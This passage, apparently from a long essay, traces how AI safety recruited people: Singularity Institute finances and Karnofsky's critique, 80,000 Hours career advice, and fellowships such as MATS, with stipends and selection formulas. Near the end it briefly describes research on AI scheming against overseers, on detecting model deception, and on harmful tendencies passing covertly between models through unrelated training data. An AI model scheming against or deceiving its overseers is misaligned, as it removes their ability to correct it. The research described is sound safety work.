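Together the four earned $226,000, well below the lowest annual rate Anthropic now advertises for a single research resident. Yudkowsky's salary was comfortable, but a good programmer in the San Francisco area could easily have found a job that paid more than Salamon's.

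The Fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 over a full year, which was not much less than the four salaries combined. By then some fellows received money as well as room and board. According to one sentence in the notes, all of them received $1,500 a month, but according to the next, only three people did, including Jasen Murray, who ran the programme. The Institute spent about $500,000 a year in all. It had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel.

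When Karnofsky asked whether more money would let the Institute do more, the staff said they had no immediate plans for it. They were still preparing for a project to build a superhuman "Friendly AI", which could one day cost several million dollars a year. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, Salamon and a colleague were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals, and Vassar wanted to set up a panel of experts on subjects such as nutrition.

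### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky was already sceptical by June 2010, when he wrote on GiveWell's blog (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that he didn't see the Institute as a strong opportunity for a donor. In the 2011 interview he told the staff that he had little sense of whether they had the right team. He wanted to see achievements that would impress an outsider, such as patents, publications or a commercial product, and suggested speech recognition or translation.

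The staff answered that they had changed direction several times. Yudkowsky had dropped Flare, for example, after deciding that it solved the wrong problem. The staff also feared that publishing anything useful for building AI could help somebody else build a dangerous one. This made it harder for them to prove their competence by sharing what they had discovered, but it didn't excuse everything that Karnofsky went on to criticise.

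Karnofsky (May 2012) explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the Institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was among those who commented on a draft. Three of Karnofsky's objections concerned the theory behind the Institute's work.

Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the Institute had designed an AI whose goals it believed were safe, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched the AI on. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that a single undetected error here would be fatal. If he was right, recruiting couldn't save the project, because even the most brilliant team would need experiments.

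Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation but then acts on the result itself. He argued that a very intelligent tool would have no goals of its own and no reason to deceive anybody, and could help people work out how to build a safe agent. He thought the Institute might be making a catastrophe more likely by concentrating on agents.

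In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reader pointed out that people who follow a complicated plan without understanding it can do as much harm as a machine that acts alone. A systems administrator described how tools turn into agents at work. He would write a program that answered a question, and once it answered reliably, he let it act on the answer because he didn't want to keep being interrupted. He has turned out to be right about how people behave, since companies that first offered chatbots that only answered questions now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

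Karnofsky's remaining theoretical objection was that the Institute's work would matter only if AI jumped to superhuman ability. He expected specialised systems to change the world first and make any theory written in 2012 irrelevant.

The second half of Karnofsky's critique was about the people. He liked that they were sincere and valued being right over being polite. But they seemed to think they were more rational than other people, and he saw no good evidence for it. He would have expected such people to have successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. He thought this belief had made them too selective, so they hired and listened to people who already shared their assumptions. They published little for the size of their staff, and spent much of their time on rationality training and blog posts. Somebody had also stolen $118,803 from the Institute, more than a fifth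 of its budget for the year.

Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the Institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because the stakes were so high. He rejected this argument, as had the staff when he interviewed them. He concluded that donors would probably help the Institute's mission more by withholding money than by giving it.

In a conversation published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the Institute's donors, whether the Institute had produced papers or tools that would help to make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little about its research, and that its most important contribution by far was to point out the problem in the first place. This seems a fair defence of the early years, but it's a weaker reason to go on paying the same people to solve the problem.

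### Muehlhauser's reforms

The Institute already had a new manager. Luke Muehlhauser had joined as a research fellow in September 2011 and became executive director that November, with no management experience. He read Karnofsky's critique before it appeared, and generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one that the Institute had never answered clearly. He later wrote a full *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, but his first response was a comment listing what had changed since he arrived. These are some of the items:

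| Before September 2011 | May 2012 |
|---|---|
| Very few peer-reviewed publications | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years together |
| Staff did nearly all the work themselves | Remote collaborators did most of it |
| No strategic plan | A plan that the board had approved |
| Little direct management and no work logs | Muehlhauser read everyone's work log and met each of them regularly |
| No list of the research problems | A long list with references |
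| So little monitoring that a thief took $118,000 before anyone noticed | Three or four people regularly checked the accounts |

Karnofsky dated the theft to 2009 and Muehlhauser to 2010. The Institute had won court judgments to recover much of the money. Muehlhauser was modest about the list, saying the Institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". He did not take all the credit, since Willey, hired in December 2009, had already set up monthly board meetings and financial reports.

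He and Yudkowsky then disagreed in public about why the improvements had taken so long. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Institute could not have made them with the money it used to have. Muehlhauser replied that many of them had cost very little. The list of research problems had taken him sixteen hours, and much of the rest was standard advice from a *For Dummies* guide to running a nonprofit. When he became director and telephoned the Institute's advisors, most of them said the Institute had never asked for their advice.

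Yudkowsky explained in the same comments that he hadn't meant to blame a lack of money. He said he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. Donations had kept it going until it could take a chance on Muehlhauser. In 2000 Yudkowsky had written that he didn't have a founder's personality and had asked for somebody who did. By his own account, it took almost twelve years to find a person who could do the job.

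The Visiting Fellows programme might have produced a manager sooner. One commenter remembered that it existed mostly to sort people into useful roles, including those of the existing managers. Another, who knew the programme from the inside, doubted this because the Institute gave fellows points for writing conference papers and for the votes their LessWrong posts received, but none for improving the organisation. The only chores that counted were cleaning the house and giving people lifts. When this commenter offered to help run the Institute, they were told that anyone so competent should start another business. The two recollections conflict, but the second is much more specific. If it's accurate, the Institute turned away help it needed with management while rewarding fellows for writing and argument, which it already had plenty of.

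Another commenter had watched two charities that support Wikipedia struggle through the same change, from a "tax-deductible band of conspirators" to an organisation with professional staff. He said it usually takes years and everyone feels stupid afterwards, which makes the Institute look fairly normal. A different reader worried that the Institute had ignored the experts and basic textbooks on nonprofit management, and asked whether it had perhaps also ignored the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Nobody can settle that from the state of the accounts, but it was a fair question to put to people who relied so much on their own judgement.

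Some of the new jobs were ordinary. In *The Singularity Institute is hiring remote HTML WordPress*, the Institute offered $12 an hour, with the prospect of more, to people who would move old conference transcripts to its new website. Applicants had to know basic web design and work at least twenty hours a week, but the Institute didn't ask them to care about the end of the world. It also told them that "age and credentials are irrelevant."

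### Superhero mathematicians

The Institute hadn't given up on building the AI itself. In June 2012, a month after the critique, Muehlhauser set out a hiring plan in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. He wasn't sure the Institute should host such a team, but he thought preparing for one would be useful anyway, because it would improve the organisation and attract talented people to the cause.

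He called the people he wanted "superhero mathematicians". They had to be good enough to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because the team would need to invent a lot of new mathematics. They had to be trustworthy, because most of the work would be on the design of AI and could be dangerous if handled carelessly. They also had to be altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and so committed to reducing the risk from AI that no hedge fund could hire them away with the team's secrets.

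Muehlhauser admitted that there might be almost nobody on Earth who met all these conditions, so the Institute would have to create such people. Mathematical ability seemed hardest to teach, so the Institute would start with people who already had it and train them in rationality and the risks of AI. It would then concentrate on the few who became deeply committed, choose the most trustworthy and determined of them, and give them a three-month trial. In 2009 Salamon had asked for passion about the cause from the start. Under the new plan, a talented teenager could begin without that passion but would need it to join the final team, as would everyone else.

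This last condition drew the most serious objection. A commenter argued that a highly rational person would think AI risk was probably the best thing to work on, but would be fairly uncertain and ready to change course if new evidence appeared. Choosing the most committed people might therefore get the Institute worse thinkers. The same commenter noted that the plan seemed to call for one philosopher like Yudkowsky and a group of mathematicians, and asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. Karnofsky had just criticised the Institute for hiring people who shared its assumptions, and the plan did little to prevent that from happening again. The reason for requiring commitment was to keep secrets, which was reasonable if the secrets were as dangerous as Muehlhauser believed, but a secretive team whose members think alike has few ways to find out that it's wrong.

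Other readers asked why the Institute valued the Olympiad. One gold medallist had hardly used his mathematics since university and doubted that the medal predicted much in his case. No employer had contacted him because of it in twenty years. A medallist from a chemistry olympiad said that two of his teammates were studying medicine "to make money". Defenders replied that Muehlhauser meant a level of ability, not the medal itself, and that there are few other ways to identify gifted teenagers. Original research would be better evidence, but supervisors often plan school students' projects in advance. The defenders were probably right about teenagers, but a teenager would need another five or ten years of study before doing useful research.

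One reader also thought that many people who do well in competitions attribute their success to luck, and so would never answer an appeal for high scorers. Salamon had tried to solve this problem in 2009 by telling everyone to apply.

### From the Institute to MIRI

Around the same time, the Institute was considering other ways to attract talent. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* suggested sponsoring the Olympiad and a programming contest for high school students, and keeping a list of people for promising students to talk to. It also proposed publishing a list of open problems in Friendly AI and sending it to anyone who might like the problems. Even readers who didn't think AI was dangerous might find them interesting enough to work on.

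That approach fitted the Institute's turn to mathematical research in January 2013, when it became MIRI. It had also been moving its rationality training into a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. In October 2013 Karnofsky asked who at MIRI was doing what. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser and two colleagues ran the administration and organised research workshops. Muehlhauser was also contacting technical people who might want to attend. That left Yudkowsky free to describe the open problems as quickly as possible, as he wanted to, perhaps on Facebook at first. Paul Christiano, a young researcher with a silver medal from the Olympiad, was developing a piece of mathematical logic from a November 2012 workshop.

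Joining a workshop takes less commitment than spending a summer in a shared house did. A mathematician can attend one, make progress on a problem and go back to a university job without having decided that the fate of humanity depends on that problem. Present-day fellowships are more like the house in Santa Clara, though most now pay participants.

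## How career advice turned a calling into a choice among jobs

In 2009, people seeking career advice on AI safety got it from Anna Salamon in the comments under a blog post. Three years later Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives free career advice and is named after the number of hours in an average working life. It is part of effective altruism rather than the circle around Yudkowsky, and AI wasn't its original focus. Many of its early readers wanted to do good but hadn't chosen a problem to work on, so its staff needed a way to compare problems as well as jobs.

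### Comparing problems

People who want to do good usually pick a cause they feel strongly about. In *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013), 80,000 Hours advised them to compare causes by how much good they could do in each.

The comparison is based on scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go into it. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls solvability, is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of what one more person would add. A terrible problem can score low if many capable people already work on it, because a newcomer will mostly do work that someone else would soon have done.

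In 2016 the charity scored ten problems on a scale where two extra points meant ten times as promising. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, risks from AI came first and were rated over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, which came last. That ratio depends heavily on assumptions, probably most of all on how much future generations count. Readers could take a quiz to see the results under their own assumptions.

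The case for working on AI still has the same form. 80,000 Hours (2026) argues that the stakes could include human extinction, that people can still influence the laws and norms around AI because these are only now taking shape, and that a few thousand people work on the problem while millions work on conventional social issues. That is more people than McAleese counted, but both numbers are tiny compared with millions. Calling a problem neglected only means that too few people are working on it, which is a weaker claim than "no one else will".

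### Comparing jobs

According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Career choice framework*, 80,000 Hours compares jobs that deal with the same problem on role impact, career capital, job satisfaction and personal fit. Role impact is the good you do through the job itself. Career capital is what you gain from the job that makes you more useful later, such as skills, contacts and a reputation, so it matters most early in a career. Personal fit is how well you are likely to do the work. In the version that *Career framework* describes, personal fit multiplies the sum of the other factors, so even an excellent job scores low for somebody who would be bad at it.

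The impact of taking a job is hard to judge because someone else might have done the same work. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you take the job and what would have happened if you hadn't. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and revives the victim, but damages the victim's spine. The paramedics would have revived the victim without that injury, so the bystander made things worse. Another career adviser, Probably Good, applies the same reasoning in *Counterfactual Impact* (2023) to a doctor, some of whose patients would otherwise have gone to other doctors.

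### A programmer with three options

Suppose a programmer wants to help with AI safety and has three options. The numbers are invented and represent what a well-informed donor would pay, on top of the salary, for the results of a year's work.

She could write software for a research group, where her work would be worth $400,000, but the runner-up would do work worth $380,000. She could run operations (hiring, accounts, office space) for a small organisation that trains researchers, where her work would be worth $200,000. If she turned that job down, it would stay empty for six months, and then a less suitable person would do work worth $60,000 by the end of the year. Or she could stay at her present company and donate $75,000 of her salary, which nobody else would have given.

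| Option | If she takes it | If she doesn't | Difference she makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research software | $400,000 | $380,000 | $20,000 |
| Operations | $200,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| Donating | $75,000 | $0 | $75,000 |

She would produce the most in the software job but make the least difference there. On these numbers, she should take the operations job.

Personal fit could change that. If she hated accounts and did the operations job half as well, she would produce $100,000 of value, and the difference she made would fall from $140,000 to $40,000, so she would do more good by donating. Career capital could change it too, especially if she is young. 80,000 Hours warns that strangers reading a CV understand research more easily than organising a fellowship, and that moving from research into such work is easier than moving back.

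The runner-up's next job also matters. If the programmer takes the software job, the runner-up is free to work elsewhere. Suppose there is an even chance that they fill another safety job, worth $300,000, that would otherwise have stayed empty. On average that adds $150,000 to the value of the software job, which rises to $170,000 and now ranks first. The ranking has reversed because of a stranger's plans, which the programmer is unlikely to know.

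In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that the direct impact of a job is typically near zero, because somebody else would have done it, and used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. Todd apologised in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). He wrote that the argument proves only that you make less difference than you appear to, perhaps half as much, because employers often struggle to find anyone suitable and the best candidate may be much better than the next. He feared that 80,000 Hours had put people off jobs in valuable organisations, including its own.

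Even with his correction, the programmer still needs to know how good the runner-up is. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* recommends asking the hiring manager, who has at least seen the other applications.

The charity has also claimed that a secretary to the researchers behind a COVID-19 trial, which may have saved over a million lives, probably did more good than most people ever will. That is true only if the secretary was hard to replace. In *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a sceptic similarly argues that research assistants have no counterfactual impact if someone else would have done the job equally well. A good assistant can still do a lot of good by saving a researcher time that nobody else would have saved, but the importance of the research alone doesn't show this.

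### Making a difference and finishing the job

The programmer's calculations don't include whether AI turns out to be safe. She treats what everyone else will do as fixed and looks for the place where one more person adds most, which economists call thinking at the margin. If she does $140,000 worth of extra good and the catastrophe happens anyway, she still chose well by this reasoning, but by Harry's standard she failed, along with everyone else who took on the problem.

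The two ways of thinking often lead to the same job. Someone who had taken responsibility for the whole problem might notice that the training organisation had nobody to do its accounts, and do them. Harry could also accept 80,000 Hours' advice to readers that what matters is that more good gets done, not that they do it themselves.

But career advice and heroic responsibility sometimes conflict. If a capable person is already doing a job, the adviser sends the programmer somewhere else. Under heroic responsibility she can go, but she has to keep checking that the job is getting done, as Hermione would have to check on McGonagall. If she takes the operations job and comes to think that the organisation is training its researchers to work on the wrong questions, an adviser might help her compare her job with others again. Under heroic responsibility, she is responsible for fixing the problem,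 even though her job is to do the accounts.

Career advice and a calling differ most when the chances of success look poor. A career adviser ranks a problem lower when it is less tractable, so a person who follows the ranking will work on something more promising. Yudkowsky, in "Shut up and do the impossible!", advised people to keep working on the problem.

In an interview about his new book, Todd told Qureshi (2026) that he feels a bit less stressed if he is "doing my part". Harry would call this playing the role of a responsible person. Todd's attitude is easier to live with and leaves room for people of ordinary courage. But a thousand people can each do their part well while their combined work falls short, and it may be nobody's job to notice. 80,000 Hours does some of that job by looking for gaps in the field and trying to send people to fill them, though the people it advises then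 have to trust the charity's view of the whole field.

### How the advice turned towards AI

AI stayed at the top of 80,000 Hours' list after 2016, but the charity's programmes gave the subject varying amounts of attention. In its early years, the charity had also promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. The collapse of FTX changed how that advice looked, because the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous person to follow it. The 2023 edition of the charity's career guide discussed him as a cautionary tale and put more weight on avoiding harm.

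The larger change came in early 2025, when the charity decided to put its active effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives two reasons: AGI might arrive much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier, and people had limited time to influence it before governments settled the rules. The ranking stayed the same, but writers would produce almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AI, and jobs outside AI would have to meet a higher standard to be listed on the job board.

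The announcement originally said AGI was plausible by 2030. After January 2026 the charity changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. It called the strategy a bet that might fail, and said that some people who want to do the most good should still work on something else.

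By 2026 the advice included many jobs that did not involve inventing safe AI. Todd told Qureshi that AI risk used to sound like a single technical challenge, with little for anyone but researchers to do. When 80,000 Hours asked organisations what staff they lacked, many mentioned operations, including accounting and finding offices. Todd also saw a great need for people in communications and government. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists nine career paths, among them grantmaking, advocacy, computer security and work related to China. Todd's book, which came out in May 2026 with two new chapters on AI, gives readers who have no cause in mind a strong argument for one and a range of jobs to choose from.

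### A call with an adviser

People can also ask for advice about their own situation. 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* explains how. You fill in a short form about the careers you are considering, and a couple of paragraphs is enough. If the charity thinks it can help, you answer more questions and book a video call. The adviser goes through your options, suggests next steps, such as applying for a fellowship, and can introduce you to experts and people who are hiring. Some advisers stay in touch afterwards.

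The charity looks for people who have social impact as one of their main career goals, think about it analytically and could excel in a challenging career. Applicants don't need a finished plan. An AI system helps sort the applications, using criteria that staff drew from more than 20,000 applications they had reviewed by hand. When staff are highly confident that its decision matches their judgement, the decision can stand without anyone reading the application again.

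| Year | Applications | Calls | Average usefulness rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 6.03 |

80,000 Hours held about one advising call for every three applications in 2020, but only one for every seven by 2024. The charity had become more selective and was short of advisers. According to its *Half-year update*, its four advisers planned roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026. It has since advertised for more advisers, who would each hold 10 to 12 calls a week.

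80,000 Hours reports that 95% of the people it has advised would recommend the calls to a friend, and that 76% said they had changed to a higher-impact plan. These figures are good evidence that people like the calls and that the calls affect their plans, but weaker evidence of how much good the calls do. The advisees are judging their new plans partly by ideas they learned from 80,000 Hours, and the charity chose to speak to people it thought it could help.

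It applies a stricter test to its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates. Between 2023 and mid-2025, the staff ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements where the search had made some difference. In 15 of them, all from the first half of 2025, the employer hired someone who hadn't applied by another route and whom it wasn't otherwise considering. The two services do different things, so their rates needn't match, but the headhunting figure is based on actual jobs and an attempt to find out what would have happened without the search.

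### What people in the field say influenced them

Coefficient Giving has surveyed people about what brought them into the work. Asya Bergal, who makes grants there for recruiting and training, describes the surveys in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). In 2023 her team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff of research and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Each listed, in their own words, the four most important influences on their career.

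Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. 80,000 Hours, in its guide to fieldbuilding, gives this as "over 60%". The most common answers were:

| Influence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |

Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and that people who knew which organisation was running the survey may have had its grantees in mind. The answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022. The sample probably missed people who followed the advice, disliked the work and left. Someone who named 80,000 Hours as an influence might also have ended up in the same job without it. The survey makes it very likely that organised recruiting affected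 many careers, but it doesn't show how many people would otherwise have stayed away.

The heroic tradition and the career advice also reached some of the same people. Ryan Kidd, who runs the fellowship programme MATS, ranked his influences for Bergal by importance. He put a university effective altruism group first. HPMOR came fourth, for introducing him to heroic responsibility.

### Who gains from the advice

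The best argument for career advice is that it reached people whom the Singularity Institute would have frightened off. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that as a student he had expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". In a call with 80,000 Hours, he learned that he was being too perfectionist and could try the work without committing to it for life. The adviser also put him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but hadn't got round to approaching.

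Nanda had read HPMOR at fourteen, so he already had some exposure to heroic ideas. Catherine Brewer's route was more ordinary. She found 80,000 Hours before university by searching the internet for careers, though she gives more credit to friends at Oxford and to a summer fellowship. She now makes grants for AI governance at Coefficient Giving. Bergal chose these stories to illustrate success, so they can't show how often advice works, but they do show that someone could enter AI safety by gathering information and trying things out, which Yudkowsky's 2002 recruiting page had hardly encouraged.

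The advice also gave people who wanted to be sidekicks, like Dixon-Luinenburg, a better reason to join. An adviser can tell them that running an office well may do more good than becoming another researcher, and can often name an employer who needs them.

### Too many people for the same jobs

80,000 Hours had more than 560,000 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2024. Its *AI safety technical research* describes this work as possibly among the highest-impact careers the charity has found. If enough people follow this recommendation, a job that was neglected when the advice was written may be crowded by the time they have trained for it. There are already signs of this. One round of a three-month policy fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy institute, drew thousands of applications, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the fellowship.

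80,000 Hours can fairly reply that it publicised this example itself, to persuade more people to take the neglected job. A later version of its framework also offers a partial remedy by including relative fit, which means what you are good at compared with other people in the community. Two readers with different talents should therefore reach different answers. But it's much easier to read a ranking than to work out your relative fit, and most people who ask for a call to discuss it don't get one.

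*The career and the community* (2019) proposes starting in another field. Graduates could spend a couple of years working towards a senior position there, and try a different field if it wasn't going well. If nothing worked out, they could still apply to organisations that work directly on the problem. The post tentatively suggests they could then be more than ten times as valuable to those organisations as before. This approach would spread people across more careers and bring in outside experience. But it takes time, and a student who expects AGI in three years can't spend ten years becoming an executive. Todd answers that not everybody should plan for the shortest timeline. Senior officials can have their greatest influence now, while new graduates may do better to prepare for a world where AI takes longer.

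People who are already doing something useful can also feel pressure to work on AI. In the discussion under Bergal's post, a commenter said they had met dozens of people who seemed to feel this pressure whatever their skills or interests, and asked why someone who had spent ten years feeding the homeless should switch. Someone replied that AI safety needs managers, recruiters and communicators as well as researchers, and that many capable people stay out because they underrate themselves. They added that they knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who were now doing exceptional work on AI risk.

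Two successful doctors show that such a move is possible, but not that most people in that position should make it. 80,000 Hours agrees that some shouldn't. But it has done little or no research on careers unrelated to AI since 2025, so it can tell the person who feeds the homeless to keep doing that work but has less advice on how to do it better. It refers people with other priorities to organisations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

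## Fellowships, degrees and other ways to qualify

An adviser at 80,000 Hours may well tell a newcomer to apply for a fellowship. The best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which started in 2021 and counted 631 alumni by the time it advertised its winter 2027 programme. Its fellows spend twelve weeks on a research project, mostly in Berkeley or London, with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. They get room and board, as the Singularity Institute's Visiting Fellows did in 2009, but they also get $6,400 a month.

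### How a MATS fellowship works

People who wanted to start at MATS in January 2027 had to apply by September 6, 2026. They chose one or more of seven tracks, including experiments on AI systems, biosecurity and founding new organisations. MATS told them to set aside a few hours for the form. They had to describe their background, write two answers of up to 600 words, name two referees, and take a 20-minute test of reasoning about numbers, probabilities and shapes.

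Applicants who passed this round and wanted to do experimental work could then face a three-to-five-hour coding exercise and a test of "research taste", the ability to tell which research questions are worth pursuing and how to approach them.

The remaining applicants chose particular "streams", which are research agendas led by one or more mentors, each with its own application questions. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often interviewed people or set them a trial task, and ranked the ones they wanted. The applicants had ranked the streams too, and MATS used both sets of rankings to decide who got an offer. Someone whose favourite mentor preferred other people could therefore still get a place with another mentor.

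Most fellows spend the first few weeks choosing a project with their mentor and finding out how the mentor likes to work. According to *Applying to MATS*, they also have to learn what good progress looks like in research that has no set endpoint. Each fellow has a research manager, a staff member who helps keep the project on course. Fellows on technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing.

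About two weeks after the MATS programme ends, some fellows begin an extension of six to twelve months, in which they work more independently for $7,680 a month. More than 80% of those who apply get it. A fellow could therefore spend over a year with MATS before looking for a job.

### From 2,210 applicants to about 90 jobs

Until 2026, mentors read all the applications to their own streams. For the summer 2026 programme, MATS introduced a central process that filtered out some applications before any mentor saw them. The figures in the table below, up to the number of offers, come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The last row is a projection, which assumes that everyone accepted their offer and that 75% of them will end up in the field, the same share as among MATS fellows who finished before 2026.

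| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an application | 2,210 | 100% |
| Reached the mentors | About 600 | 27% |
| Received an offer | About 120 | 5% |
| Will work in AI safety or security (projected) | About 90 | 4% |

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, did much of the early sorting. It rejected people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and then marked the others against written criteria. For experimental research, MATS combined the marks like this:

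score = 0.50 × relevance × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical mark was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Relevance was 1 if people's experience directly matched the streams they had chosen, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.6 if it was distant.

Suppose two applicants each get 80 out of 100 for everything, but one has studied language models and the other how fluids flow. The first scores 80 and the second scores 64. Even a perfect mark for research would raise the second only to 70. The formula is a sensible way to find people who can produce something in twelve weeks. But MATS also says it looks for talent not found through the usual routes, and the formula makes it hard for a very good researcher from a distant field to reach a mentor.

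The 75% figure doesn't show that MATS got its alumni their jobs. MATS had picked about one in twenty from a large group of people who already wanted to do this work, and some of them would have entered the field without it. In a class of 120, a 75% employment rate means that 90 people work in AI safety. If 60% of the class would have done so anyway, MATS added 18 people to the field. If only 20% would have, it added 66.

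To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to follow similar people who didn't attend. MATS could compare the applicants who just missed an offer with those who just got one, or fill its last few places by lottery. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which describes a dataset of about 600 fellows, lists counterfactual impact as an open question, and its author couldn't think of a way to measure it.

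MATS has also asked its alumni what they gained. In an analysis of its 2025 survey, which 123 people answered, MATS reports these benefits:

| Benefit | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and the results are consistent with this. In every cohort listed, at least 83% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, compared with 75% of alumni overall. In an earlier MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These are self-reported estimates, but they are estimates of what MATS changed, and they suggest a smaller effect than the employment rate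 does.

### How other fellowships compare

Other programmes differ a good deal in length and pay. Pivotal and LASR Labs both run research fellowships in London. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs Astra. *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) describes it as fully funded for five months. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. The table converts each stipend to a monthly rate.

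| Programme | Length | Stipend per month |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | About £2,900 to £3,900 |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | About £5,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | About $16,700 |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 |

The Pivotal figure comes from Harvard career services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*, an advertisement for the early 2026 programme, and the LASR Labs and Astra figures come from cleverhack. The Anthropic figure comes from *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the programme's details that gives $3,850 a week. Some programmes also pay for housing, meals or travel, so the table may understate or overstate the differences in how much fellows can save.

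The Anthropic programme is also the hardest to get into. According to estimates that cleverhack cites, it accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, while other selective full-time programmes accept 3% to 10% and part-time remote ones about 20%.

Over 40% of the first Anthropic fellows joined the company full time. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that 70% of its recent fellows are on paid extensions of up to six months. These figures aren't comparable, because Pivotal's covers further training, Anthropic's covers jobs with one employer, and MATS's covers any job in the field.

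SPAR is part-time and remote, so people can take part without leaving a job or a degree. It listed 137 projects for spring 2026 and presents itself partly as a way to find out whether research suits you. SPAR says in *Research program for AI risks* that its participants have had papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences and that some have received job offers. GovAI, an organisation that studies how governments and companies should manage AI, offers something closer to a policy apprenticeship, in which fellows spend three months on a project with a supervisor. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), some fellows are at the start of their careers and others are established professionals new to the subject. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) introduces 36 fellows.

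### What fellows work on

Fellows can make discoveries in a few months. In one project that Anthropic describes, fellows took a language model with a strong preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. When they trained a second model on those numbers, it developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the fellows filtered the data carefully. The effect appeared only when both models started out as the same model. A company that trains one AI on another's output could therefore pass on a fault that nobody can find by reading the data.

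Pranjal Garg had been applying for short research posts in AI safety for several months, mostly without success, and had read many project descriptions. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg used these descriptions to study which research directions the field is backing. Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had published, and labelled each with its research themes, such as mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what is going on inside a neural network.

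Pivotal's mentors have also offered projects on scheming (an AI secretly working against its overseers), law, strategies for middle-sized countries, and tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. SPAR's projects have included an attempt to detect deception from a model's internal signals, and a comparison of the rules for screening synthetic DNA orders with rules in other industries.

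Garg's method is a good way to see what newcomers are offered, but a weaker guide to what the field as a whole believes. A project counts once whether it takes one fellow or five, and a long list like SPAR's can outweigh a shorter one from a programme whose fellows work full time. The lists also show only the projects that the organisers accepted. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS heard from 87 would-be mentors who together wanted 223 fellows, but it had only about 80 places. It used experts' opinions of different research directions to help choose mentors.

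### Degrees, papers and references

The Singularity Institute had little reason to care about degrees, because no university taught AI safety and Yudkowsky had never attended high school or college. It instead had to judge people by their competition medals, by their writing, or by living with them for a summer, and outsiders could not easily check its judgement.

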